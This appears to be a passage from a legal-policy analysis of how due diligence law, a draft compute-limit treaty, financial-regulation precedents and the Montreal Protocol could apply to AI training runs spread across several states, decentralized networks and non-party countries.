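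In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina challenged Uruguay's authorization of mills on a river the two countries share. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult as their river treaty required, but had not broken its duty to prevent pollution. A host state can therefore break a duty to give notice even if the activity proves harmless. The court also said that due diligence requires a state not only to pass rules but also to enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators.

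Any company that mines the deep seabed outside national jurisdiction needs a sponsoring state, which must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this duty in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It concluded that a sponsor is responsible if it fails to adopt and enforce suitable measures, even though the company is private, but not for every violation the company commits. Riskier activities require stricter measures, and measures that were once diligent may become inadequate as knowledge improves.

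The duty can reach beyond a state's borders. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia's duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica depended on its capacity to influence the people who committed it, not on control of the territory. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. But the court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and did not announce a general duty to prevent every kind of wrong.

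In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to greenhouse gas emissions in an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding. It called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the threat is so serious. The opinion is most relevant to distributed training where it discusses harm that many states cause together. The court said that a duty to prevent such harm can arise even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share, and that states must assess how activities under their jurisdiction add to those elsewhere.

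Someone who accused B of failing in this duty would therefore have to show that B knew or should have known of the problem, that it had the capacity to act, that the risk was serious enough to require action, and that B did not take reasonable measures.

### The dispute over cyberspace

In debates about cyberattacks, governments disagree about whether the same duty applies to computers. That disagreement shows how they might react to a claim that general international law already requires them to supervise rented chips.

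The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by legal experts, treats the duty as binding. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts agreed unanimously that the duty exists, but they were not speaking for governments.

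CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of the NATO-accredited cyber defense center's online toolkit, collects national positions up to 2024. It lists twelve states that accept due diligence as a binding duty, including France, Germany and Japan. The African Union took the same view in 2024. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have declined to accept it as established law, and Canada is still studying the question.

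The United Kingdom argues that states have called due diligence a non-binding norm, so there is not enough practice to make it law. New Zealand adds that any binding duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the activity. The United States doubts that due diligence is a general obligation of international law, but believes that a state must take reasonable steps once it has been notified of harmful activity.

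Israel argues that a rule from environmental law doesn't transfer well to cyberspace, because a government can oversee a polluting power plant, but cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. This is a reasonable objection to holding states responsible for every infected laptop. It is much weaker for a data center with hundreds of AI chips, which resembles the power plant more than the internet because it has an address, an operator and a large electricity bill.

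Some states that accept the duty have addressed B's situation almost exactly. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the people responsible are in the host state or use its infrastructure remotely. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attacker is.

Scholars also disagree. Kenny, of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, argues that due diligence is always part of some specific rule and cannot create obligations for every area of activity. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias describe a patchwork of existing protective obligations and reject the choice between one special cyber rule and no duty.

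Both views support writing the duty into a compute treaty, where it would bind the parties whichever view is correct. Leaving it implied would be risky, especially in an agreement led by the United States and China. The United States is skeptical of such a duty. China describes it in mandatory language but extends it to any use of a state's territory that undermines "national security or interests", which is far broader than a limit on training.

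### Whether large training runs cause the right kind of harm

Without a treaty, someone would have to show that a training run threatens significant harm to other states. Training itself mainly uses electricity and changes numbers stored in a data center. If the model harms anyone abroad, it will usually be because someone later uses, releases or steals it, whereas the fumes in Trail Smelter caused harm across the border without anyone taking a further step.

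The example run is a particularly weak case. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They chose that threshold because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. The limit includes a safety margin, so exceeding it by 10 percent is not good evidence that the model poses a serious risk.

On the other hand, the duty to prevent applies before any damage has occurred, and the International Court of Justice measures risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. A small chance of catastrophe could therefore be enough to trigger the duty. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction, since the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that a state must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". Some states would also extend the duty beyond pollution.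 Norway applies it to hazardous activities of any kind, and Costa Rica includes non-physical harm.

General law probably does not oblige B to stop a run merely because its compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The climate opinion relied on reports that governments accept as the best available science, and experts disagree much more about the dangers of AI. The argument for such a duty might succeed for a run hundreds of times larger, or for one whose developer had evidence of dangerous capabilities.

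A treaty would avoid the argument about harm, because its parties would agree in advance that exceeding the compute limit is a breach. General law would then help to determine how hard each party must try to prevent it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not settle this. Article IV obliges parties to "not permit" private runs above the limit, and a state can hardly permit a run it neither knew nor should have known about. But Article I supports a stricter reading, because it requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence, which according to the commentary must not happen even once.

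A clearer text could combine two kinds of duty, as the law on seabed mining does. Parties would have to keep records and send reports in every case, but would only have to make reasonable efforts to prevent illegal runs. B would then be in breach if it failed to send a report, but not just because a customer had deceived it.

### What B knows and when it must act

The operator of the data center in B knows that a customer has rented about 300 H100s for 30 days, but B's government may not. Under Corfu Channel, the government's control over its territory does not prove that it knew about the job. But after Pulp Mills, a government that never asked its operators for information would have trouble defending its ignorance.

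How well the developer hid the run also matters. Norway reasons that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known malware than for missing something new and sophisticated. Likewise, B should notice a foreign company that rents 300 chips for a month under its own name. B has a better excuse if the company uses several resellers and disguises the traffic between sites.

B's duties would grow as it learned more. The table applies the general standard to a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP.

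| What B has learned | What reasonable efforts would probably require |
|---|---|
| A foreign customer has booked 300 H100s for 30 days | identify the customer and ask what the job is for |
| The job exchanges model updates with sites abroad | ask for the run's total compute and a list of its sites |
| The developer declared 9×10^23 FLOP in A and B, but data also goes to N | suspend the job until the developer explains, and tell A |
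| A reports that the total will be 1.1×10^24 FLOP | stop the job and keep the records |

B could not defend itself by pointing out that its own share is below the limit. The climate opinion's reasoning on cumulative harm suggests that a state that knows it is contributing to a larger activity must consider the whole activity. Arguing that the developer would have moved the work elsewhere might not help B either. The court rejected a similar defense in the Bosnian Genocide case, although a tribunal might not extend that reasoning to a compute limit.

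B can act only within its borders, but C can order its company to stop the job, so a standard based on influence could also apply to C. Whether C has any such duty would depend on the treaty.

### What B could require from customers and operators

A host state would first need to identify its customers, including whoever directs the training when the customer is a subsidiary or reseller. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identifying customers and monitoring cloud workloads was moving too slowly to counter the splitting of runs.

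The United States has considered a duty of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal is therefore more useful as a design than as evidence of what states accept as a legal duty.

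The proposal also has a gap that matters for runs in several countries. The reports would have gone to the US government but not to the customer's home government, and the proposal was not meant to add up a run's compute across borders. If B copied it exactly, B would learn that A's company had rented the chips, but A might not.

B would therefore also need to know what the job is for and which run it belongs to. The developer could give B's operator a reference number from A's regulator, along with a signed statement of the run's total compute and sites. If the developer had no number, B's operator would refuse the job. If the number belonged to a run of 9×10^23 FLOP at two sites, B could later compare the statement with what the operator observed.

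Records of chip time would show whether the job matched its description. Three hundred H100s working for 30 days provide 216,000 chip-hours, which fits the declared 3×10^23 FLOP. Even at full rated speed, the chips would perform only 7.7×10^23 FLOP, so these records could not reveal the breach by themselves. They would help catch a developer who under-declared the computation done in B, and help check B's figure against those from other states.

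B could use the same arithmetic to exempt small customers. The draft treaty requires reports on training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, and one H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would take about 7,000 hours to do that much computation. B could exempt customers that used fewer chip-hours than this, as long as it combined all accounts under the same control and set a lower cutoff for faster chips.

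Notifying the developer's home state is the easiest of these measures and possibly the most valuable, because A can demand the company's full plans and B cannot. Albania's failure in Corfu Channel was that it gave no warning. Under the climate opinion, due diligence can also require notification and consultation when they are necessary to prevent harm. Even the United States, in its position on cyberattacks, expects a state to respond once notified, so a message from B would make it much harder for A to plead ignorance.

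Finally, B must have the legal power to stop a job. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may already be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. These powers vary between countries, and B would need to keep them over any data embassy on its territory. B could also require every rental contract to let the operator suspend a job on government orders without paying compensation. Otherwise the operator might delay for days while its lawyers reviewed the contract.

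### The duty to report and halt a run

Article IV, paragraph 2(g) of the draft treaty requires a party that discovers a run to halt it and report it to the treaty's Coalition Technical Body. The run may resume only with that body's approval. The duty applies however the party found out, so a tip from a journalist or an employee would be enough.

The paragraph applies only after a discovery. On its own, it would reward a government for not looking. The draft reduces this problem by requiring advance reports on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the developer presented the job in B as a separate run of 3×10^23 FLOP, B would have to submit its code and data, which could expose the larger run. B would have a weak claim to have discovered nothing if it had not examined that material.

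Timing is a more serious weakness. If all three sites work at a steady pace for 30 days, the run passes 10^24 FLOP on day 28. A literal reader could argue that B has no "training run above the designated thresholds" to discover until then, so B need not halt anything for the first 27 days. The duty not to permit such runs supports earlier action, but the paragraph should expressly cover runs that a developer plans to take above the limit.

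If B stopped its part on day 20, it would have contributed 2×10^23 FLOP. A and N could then complete their shares and bring the total to exactly 10^24 FLOP, which does not exceed the limit. If B stopped later, the total would exceed the limit unless A or N also cut its share short. The developer could also move B's remaining work to A or N, so B should notify A and the Coalition Technical Body on the day it stops the job.

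Paragraph 2(g) does not cover what happens if B makes a mistake. B's officials might halt a lawful run because two customers had similar names, and leaving a large cluster idle is expensive. A treaty could let B suspend a job for a few days on reasonable suspicion and require the Coalition Technical Body to confirm or lift the suspension within that time. Without such a procedure, hosts might wait until they are certain and act too late.

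### Small hosts and confidential customers

Under the due diligence standard, a small host state is partly excused if it has no specialists who can inspect AI training. The International Court of Justice expects more from states with greater resources, and a state that lacks the means to obtain or use scientific information may not be at fault for failing to act on it. The African Union likewise limits the duty in cyberspace to measures that are feasible with a state's capacity.

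If states with limited means were held to much lower standards, developers could choose to train where regulation is weak. ITLOS considered the same danger in seabed mining, where companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape stricter controls. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" and held that the general duties apply equally to developed and developing sponsors. The climate opinion is more flexible, but it also rejects limited means as a general exemption.

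For compute, it would probably be better to hold every host state to the same minimum and provide outside help with anything harder. Checking a customer's identity, storing chip-hour records and ordering an operator to stop require only a law and a few officials. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the 300 H100s in B would cost over $9 million, so a fee on large rentals could pay for much of this work. The Coalition Technical Body could examine the code for states that can't do so themselves.

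Customers worry instead about the host state itself, because a data center used for training holds the developer's software, data and model, any of which a foreign government might want. Brookings points out that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always match American interests, and that host states could use their hold over data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. A state with the power to stop illegal runs could also use it to threaten customers whose runs are legal.

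The draft treaty protects some of this information. Staff of the Coalition Technical Body would have supervised access to the data, with a log of who looked at it and safeguards against copying. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the facility. But the same article lets the Coalition Technical Body request copies of the model during and after training. The body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A company that competes with American or Chinese developers would have reason to object.

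Most of B's own duties require much less. To identify the example run, B needs the customer's name, the planned total, the list of sites and the chip-hours, but not the code, the training data or the model. Even the facts B needs can be commercially sensitive, since leading developers rarely publish where they train. B could share them only with A and the Coalition Technical Body. It should also tell customers before they sign which facts it will pass on, so that those who object can train at home.

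## Training networks that anyone can join

When a single foreign customer directs a training job, the host state can question that customer about it. This becomes harder in a permissionless network, which is decentralized and lets anyone join without approval, contribute their own chips and leave at any time. INTELLECT-1's training was decentralized but accepted only approved providers. In March 2026 the start-up Covenant AI published a larger model that it had trained with open participation.

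### How Covenant-72B worked

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training a language model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They expected each participant, or peer, to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. As in other low-communication methods, the peers worked alone for a while and then merged their results. Each round had five steps:

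1. Every peer started with the same copy of the model and trained it for 20 minutes on data assigned to that peer.
2. The peer calculated how far its parameters had moved and compressed the result. From each block of 4,096 numbers it kept only the 64 largest changes, rounded them, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This shrank the update by a factor of 146, from roughly 290 GB to 2 GB.
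3. It uploaded the update to its own account at Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service.
4. A validator scored the updates and selected up to 20 of them.
5. All the peers downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the average, so their copies were identical again.

Everything except the training itself took about 70 seconds per round.

The validator scored peers with a system called Gauntlet. For a sample of peers, it measured the model's prediction error on a small amount of data before and after applying each peer's update. It also ran quicker checks on all peers and kept a ranking from round to round. If an update reduced the error more on random data than on the peer's assigned data, the peer received a negative score, since it might have copied another peer's work. The system also rescaled the updates so that no single peer could dominate the average.

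Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Bittensor has sections called subnets for different AI tasks, and Covenant AI used Subnet 3 to coordinate the peers and reward them for their work.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers the Covenant-72B run impressive but far from the frontier. He estimates that it used about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

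### Peers, chips and thresholds

Clark's estimate assumes 20 peers with eight chips each. Other counts of the participants are higher because they measure different things.

| What the count covers | Number of peers |
|---|---|
| Updates selected in one round | at most 20, on average 16.9 |
| Updates submitted in one round | on average 24.4 |
| Different participants over the whole run | at least 70 |

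The last figure is a minimum because Lidin and colleagues counted network IDs, which can change owners. They did not count peers by country, so their figures cannot show how much of the run each host state contributed.

The rule of thumb gives 6 × (7.27×10^10) × (1.1×10^12), or about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. This is just under half the threshold for banning a run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and 48 times the treaty's 10^22 FLOP threshold for requiring a report and approval. If 20 peers had shared the work equally, each would have performed 2.4×10^22 FLOP, which is also above the reporting threshold.

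Peers joined and left during the run. Averaged over 70 participants, each peer's share was at most 7×10^21 FLOP, below the 10^22 threshold. A peer whose updates the validator always selected would have passed the threshold after about four weeks. But the peers were all training one model, so on the natural reading of the draft, someone would have to report the whole run before it started, however small the individual shares were.

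The draft's requirement that inspectors approve the run at "the training facility" fits an open network even less well, because peers can join halfway through the run, so there is no complete list of facilities to give the inspectors.

The FLOP count depends on whether it includes rejected updates. The 1.1 trillion tokens appear to cover only the selected updates, but an average of seven or eight peers per round submitted work that the validator did not use. If those peers computed as much as the others, the chips performed about 6.9×10^23 FLOP in total. A definition limited to computation that changes parameters would exclude the rejected work, while a host state that calculated FLOP from chip-hours would include it.

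The paper's figures also suggest that the network was slower than Epoch AI had estimated. With 20 peers, it processed about 236 million tokens per round, which works out to 8×10^16 FLOP per second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. At that speed, the network would need almost five months rather than 13 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A single peer with the minimum equipment, eight B200s, would fall under the draft's rules on chips. According to NVIDIA's specifications, eight B200s perform 18,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. That equals 18.2 H100s, above the draft's limit of 16 for chips outside declared facilities. Their 1.4 terabytes of memory also exceed the limit of 1.28 terabytes. A server with eight H100s, like those in INTELLECT-1, would be covered only because it was networked with others to work on the same job.

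### INTELLECT-2 and open reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect opened only part of its next run to the public. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes this run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Contributors' machines generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and trusted central machines used those attempts to update the model's parameters.

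Contributors could use consumer-grade chips, but a formula determined which problems they worked on. Each machine also had to submit a compact record of its calculations. A trusted validator could check this record up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the answer.

Anyone could register a machine, but it had to wait for a signed invitation from a central program called the orchestrator, which then assigned the machine tasks and monitored its condition. A shared ledger recorded the contributions and who owned the run. Prime Intellect could easily have identified the participating machines or stopped the run, although Jaghouar and colleagues call the contributors permissionless.

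It is therefore easy to identify who should answer for INTELLECT-2, but as with Composer 2, the run's total training compute depends on whether generating attempts counts as training. If the central machines in a similar run used 3×10^22 FLOP and the contributors used 1.2×10^23, the run would exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 only if the contributors' share counted.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

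Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to be decentralized. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly managed the network's upgrades, but Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the group. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant AI's subnets and shutting down their infrastructure.

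The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied that he could suspend rewards or that he had forced the company out. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, so their statements are weak evidence of who controlled Bittensor. If Dare was right, a government looking for someone who could stop a training run on the network would have to consider Steeves as well as the team training the model.

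Subnet 3 continued after the company left. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, an enthusiastic article from a Bittensor community site, reports that Steeves rebuilt it within four days under the name Teutonic and promised a model with 1 trillion parameters. If all the parameters were active for every token, training would pass 10^24 FLOP after 170 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Covenant-72B processed. The one Teutonic model described below is much smaller, with 10 billion parameters.

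### Who directed Covenant-72B

Letting anyone contribute chips to a training run does not determine who makes the decisions about it. The Covenant-72B paper shows that a core team made most of the decisions for that model.

| Decision or service | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Model design and training data | core team |
| Changes to the learning rate | core team |
| Selection of updates in each round | validator, under the team's scoring system |
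| Storage of updates | Cloudflare, through the peers' accounts |
| Network IDs and rewards | Bittensor and the subnet's reward system |
| Final tuning | core team |

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Around step 80,000, fewer peers were taking part than the team had planned for, so it held the rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow more time. When progress began to stall around step 110,000, the team scaled down each merged update to the model by about a third. The team made both decisions during the run, and the whole network followed them.

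Afterward, the team itself fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network. This took about 6×10^21 FLOP, or 1.3 percent of the compute used in pre-training. The fine-tuning would be too small to report if the draft treaty treated it as a separate run.

The core team would also be best placed to meet the draft's other reporting duties. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body approve a set of small modifications beforehand, and requires a report whenever someone makes such a modification. Someone running an individual peer could hand over their copy of the software but could not explain why the learning rate was about to change.

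### Four states that might answer for the run

Training Covenant-72B used too little compute to break the draft's ban. Training the same model on 2.5 trillion tokens would have taken 1.1×10^24 FLOP, as much as the example run. If a private team did this with 20 equal peers and no government involvement, states could be responsible only for failing to take reasonable steps against the run, and four of them might each blame another.

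| State | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Core team's | obtain the plan and order the team to stop | the network may continue without the team |
| Validator's | stop the selection of updates | someone could run a replacement elsewhere |
| Each contributor's | switch off the chips on its territory | other peers can take over the work |
| Storage provider's | order the provider to close the accounts | the peers could move to another provider |

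The core team's state has the strongest connection to the run, because the team can report the planned total compute in advance, like any other developer. Attribution would be harder if the team had members in several countries, so the treaty would need a default, such as the state where the organization that publishes the training software is headquartered.

The validator's state has more limited control. Without a validator, nobody selects the updates and the official run stops. But the validator only applies rules that the team wrote. If the validator is a separate company, it may know which network IDs took part without knowing where their chips are. Its state should be able to order the validator to stop, but there is less reason to hold that state responsible for the whole run.

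Each contributor supplies 5.5×10^22 FLOP, 5 percent of the total. If one state disconnects its peer, the run may hardly slow down, because Covenant AI deliberately kept more peers active than it needed. This reserve illustrates a warning from Kryś and colleagues that decentralized training could make runs harder to shut down. The contributors' states could still stop a run together by disconnecting all of its peers.

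The storage provider's state could interrupt the run quickly, since every update passed through Cloudflare. But a storage company has many customers and no say in what they train. A duty to suspend accounts after a formal request would be more reasonable than holding the company's state responsible for the run.

### The test for decentralized finance

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem with decentralized finance, in which blockchain programs trade or lend assets without a bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, addressed it in its October 2021 guidance on virtual assets. States apply FATF's standards, which are not a treaty, through their own laws.

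FATF asks whether someone maintains "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement, even if it seems decentralized or is partly automated. A creator, owner or operator with that much influence may have the same duties as any other provider of virtual asset services, but FATF does not regulate the software itself. FATF's suggested signs of influence include having a continuing business relationship with users, earning a profit from the service, and being able to set or change its parameters.

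A compute treaty could use FATF's test by placing the developer's duties on anyone with control or sufficient influence over a training run. Covenant AI would clearly meet the test, since it made the main decisions before, during and after the run. Calling the network permissionless would not exempt Covenant AI, because FATF looks at what people can do, whatever the network is called.

An ordinary peer would not meet the test, because it could not choose its data, the system limited its effect on the average, and another peer could replace it. Cloudflare would probably not meet it either, since FATF does not normally treat companies as service providers if they only supply supporting infrastructure, such as cloud storage. The validator is a borderline case because its operator's influence would depend on whether it could rewrite the scoring rules or only run the team's program. Whoever controlled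 Bittensor's rewards might also qualify, since peers have less reason to stay if nobody pays them.

The test's weakness is the word "sufficient". FATF leaves governments to judge each case, so two states could examine the same network and each conclude that the person with sufficient influence was in the other. A treaty could reduce this risk by listing powers that always count, such as changing the training software for all peers or deciding which updates enter the model. It would also need a rule for choosing among several people who qualify. The simplest rule would require them to name one lead and hold all of them responsible if they do not.

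### What the Tornado Cash cases add

The US cases over Tornado Cash show what can happen when a law depends on finding an owner. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool users' deposits to make payments more private. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up their power to change the central programs, through a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, and six users sued.

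In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allowed the government to block foreign "property", but the court held that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

In August 2025 a New York jury nonetheless convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors had argued that the developers still ran and profited from a wider service around the programs, including a website.

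*Van Loon* interpreted one American statute, so it would not bind a tribunal hearing a dispute about a compute treaty, but it is still a warning for drafters. If a treaty placed duties only on the "owner" or "operator" of a run, participants in a network might argue that their run had neither. The treaty would be safer if it named particular acts, such as supplying chips, selecting updates or publishing new training software, and required each party to regulate those acts on its territory.

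Training runs also differ from Tornado Cash in a way that helps regulators. Ethereum's computers run the Tornado Cash programs as a small part of their work for all users, and will keep doing so whether or not the developers approve. A training run needs expensive chips that people have deliberately assigned to it for weeks or months. Even if nobody can change the software, those people can withdraw their chips, and their states can order them to.

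The finished model is more like Tornado Cash. Covenant AI released its intermediate and final versions under an open license, so it cannot recall them. Someone else could continue training from any of these versions without the company's help, and it would be unfair to hold Covenant AI's home state responsible for that further training.

### A network with no directing team

Teutonic is the closest known example of training without a directing team. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, published with the 10-billion-parameter model, describes how independent participants repeatedly trained challengers to the current best version. A challenger replaced that version only if a statistical test showed that it predicted text better. Nobody had to merge the participants' updates or tell them how to train.

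Someone still had to write the rules of the competition and choose the test that decided the winner. TAO Daily credits the rebuilt system to Steeves personally. Steeves has predicted that Bittensor's subnets will run "headless", but he has also described plans for investors to shift their support to another team, or to an AI agent, that would manage a subnet. The subnet would still have a manager under those plans. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public example of a large training run in which nobody has control or sufficient influence.

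If such a network appeared, the core team's state would no longer be part of the comparison. The validator's state might not be either, if all the participants checked each other's work. The treaty would then have to rely on the states where the chips are. Each could forbid its residents to contribute to any run above 10^22 FLOP that had no registered lead. FATF similarly suggests that a government may require a regulated company to be involved in decentralized finance that has no identifiable operator.

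Such a rule would suit runs like Covenant-72B, because each peer's chips would already be in a declared facility. It would be harder to apply to a network like INTELLECT-2, where a contributor might own a single consumer chip. A state could exempt very small contributors from reporting but still require them to disconnect when the Coalition Technical Body announced that a run was illegal.

A competition like Teutonic's would also need a clear rule for counting. Suppose 60 participants each improve the winning model in turn, using 2×10^22 FLOP each. The final model would have received 1.2×10^24 FLOP of training, more than the ban allows, but each participant could claim to have conducted a separate, much smaller run. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would not prohibit these runs either if it applied to each stage separately. The treaty would have to count all the training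 behind the current version as one total, and require each new participant to publish the running total with the model. A participant about to take the total past 10^24 FLOP, and the state hosting the chips, would then know that the next stage was illegal.

Requiring a registered lead would have a drawback. Kryś and colleagues see possible benefits in decentralized AI, including access to private data that its owners would not give to a central developer, and less concentration of power in a few companies. A network loses some of its independence if a government must approve its lead. The 10^22 FLOP threshold would exempt small experiments, but a run the size of Covenant-72B could be open to everyone only if someone agreed to take responsibility for it.

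## Compute placed in states outside the agreement

Even a run with one clearly responsible developer can escape a limit if part of it takes place in a state that has not joined the agreement. In the example run, that part is the 2×10^23 FLOP performed in N.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. N therefore has no duty to limit, report or stop the work on its territory.

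N could accept a single duty, such as declaring what foreign companies compute there, without joining the agreement. Article 35 allows this if the parties intend it and N expressly agrees in writing. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement. A treaty rule can also bind outside states once it becomes customary law, but no state has accepted a compute limit yet, so there is no practice to base a custom on.

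Without N's consent, the parties can only make rules for themselves and for the people and companies they control. SPREP's *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), from the Pacific islands' environment organization, lists the two most common provisions on non-parties in environmental treaties. One obliges parties to encourage non-parties to join, and the other restricts trade with non-parties that don't meet the treaty's requirements.

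### The total with and without N

The example run is legal at 9×10^23 FLOP if the work in N is excluded, but counting that work brings the total to 1.1×10^24 FLOP, which breaks the ban.

The loophole could be far larger than this. If work in non-party states didn't count, a developer could perform 10^24 FLOP in party states and any amount elsewhere. A run the size of GPT-4's, about 2×10^25 FLOP, would be legal if 95 percent of the work were done in N.

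Including N's share imposes nothing on N, because the parties would use the figure only to judge whether A had allowed its own company to exceed the limit. The draft's definition of a training run already seems to include work done in non-parties, but a treaty should say so explicitly, because the company's lawyers would have reason to argue otherwise.

### Citizens and companies abroad

Counting the work in N is useful only if some party can regulate whoever directs it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a model for this in *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Each party must:

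- forbid people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, to do what the convention forbids the state itself;
- not permit such activities in any place under its control;
- extend its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world.

The third duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. A company is a legal person, so the duty doesn't cover a company's acts abroad.

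In the example, the company directs the run from A, so the first duty would probably be enough if a compute treaty copied it. But the company could set up a subsidiary in N and send its engineers there to direct the run. The third duty would then require A and B to apply their laws to any of the engineers who are their citizens. Neither the subsidiary nor its local staff would be covered. A compute treaty should therefore also cover companies registered in a party and the foreign companies they control.

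Criminal law can still deter the engineers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that people doing dangerous AI research should risk arrest even if they move to a non-party. However, A can't arrest anyone in N without N's help, so the threat would mostly deter people who want to go home.

The parties could also forbid their developers from using non-party data centers for any run above 10^22 FLOP. A could then show that the example run was illegal once it discovered the site in N, without establishing the exact total. The ban would stop some harmless training, but it would give data center companies in N a reason to want their government to join.

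### How the Montreal Protocol counted exports

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. These chemicals do the same damage whichever country they come from, so a factory that moved to a country outside the treaty could have undone the parties' cuts.

The protocol limits both production and consumption. UNEP's *Article 3* defines consumption by this formula:

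consumption = production + imports − exports

Each party multiplies the weight of every chemical by its power to destroy ozone, then adds up the results. CFC-11 counts as 1 and the milder HCFCs as 0.11 or less.

Since January 1, 1993, a party may not subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. Suppose a country produces 100 weighted tonnes, imports 10, and exports 20 to a party and 10 to a non-party. Its consumption is 90 tonnes under this rule, rather than the 80 it would be under the ordinary formula. The party that buys the 20 tonnes counts them as imports, but no party would count the 10 tonnes sent to the non-party if the exporter could subtract them.

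The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers' governments to join the protocol. The rule was in the 1987 text published by UNEP, so exporting countries had more than five years' warning.

The protocol also restricted trade directly. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties in 1990, and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. The export ban originally applied only to developing countries, but later amendments extended it to all parties.

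For the main CFCs, the general export ban thus began on the same day as the counting rule, so the rule made little difference. HCFCs are a better example of the rule working alone. Developed countries agreed to freeze their HCFC consumption from 1996, but the ban on exporting HCFCs to non-parties began only in 2004. Between those dates, an exporting country could still sell to a non-party but had to count the sale against its own limit.

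The trade rules exempt a non-party that meets the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it. The decisions listed with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* include one on applying this exemption to Colombia.

### Whether the trade rules brought states in

Only 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, but every country had done so by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The trade rules' contribution to this is much harder to establish.

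South Korea, which joined the protocol in 1992, is the best evidence of their influence. It produced 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets.

On the other hand, the OECD notes that hardly any developing countries except Mexico joined before the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for them. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate financial help. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and large manufacturers were already switching to substitutes. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these factors, but that the combination of money and trade restrictions was a strong incentive.

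The OECD says the protocol's trade rules had two aims, to attract members and to keep industry from moving to non-parties. In a study of the rules, Brack reports that even the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

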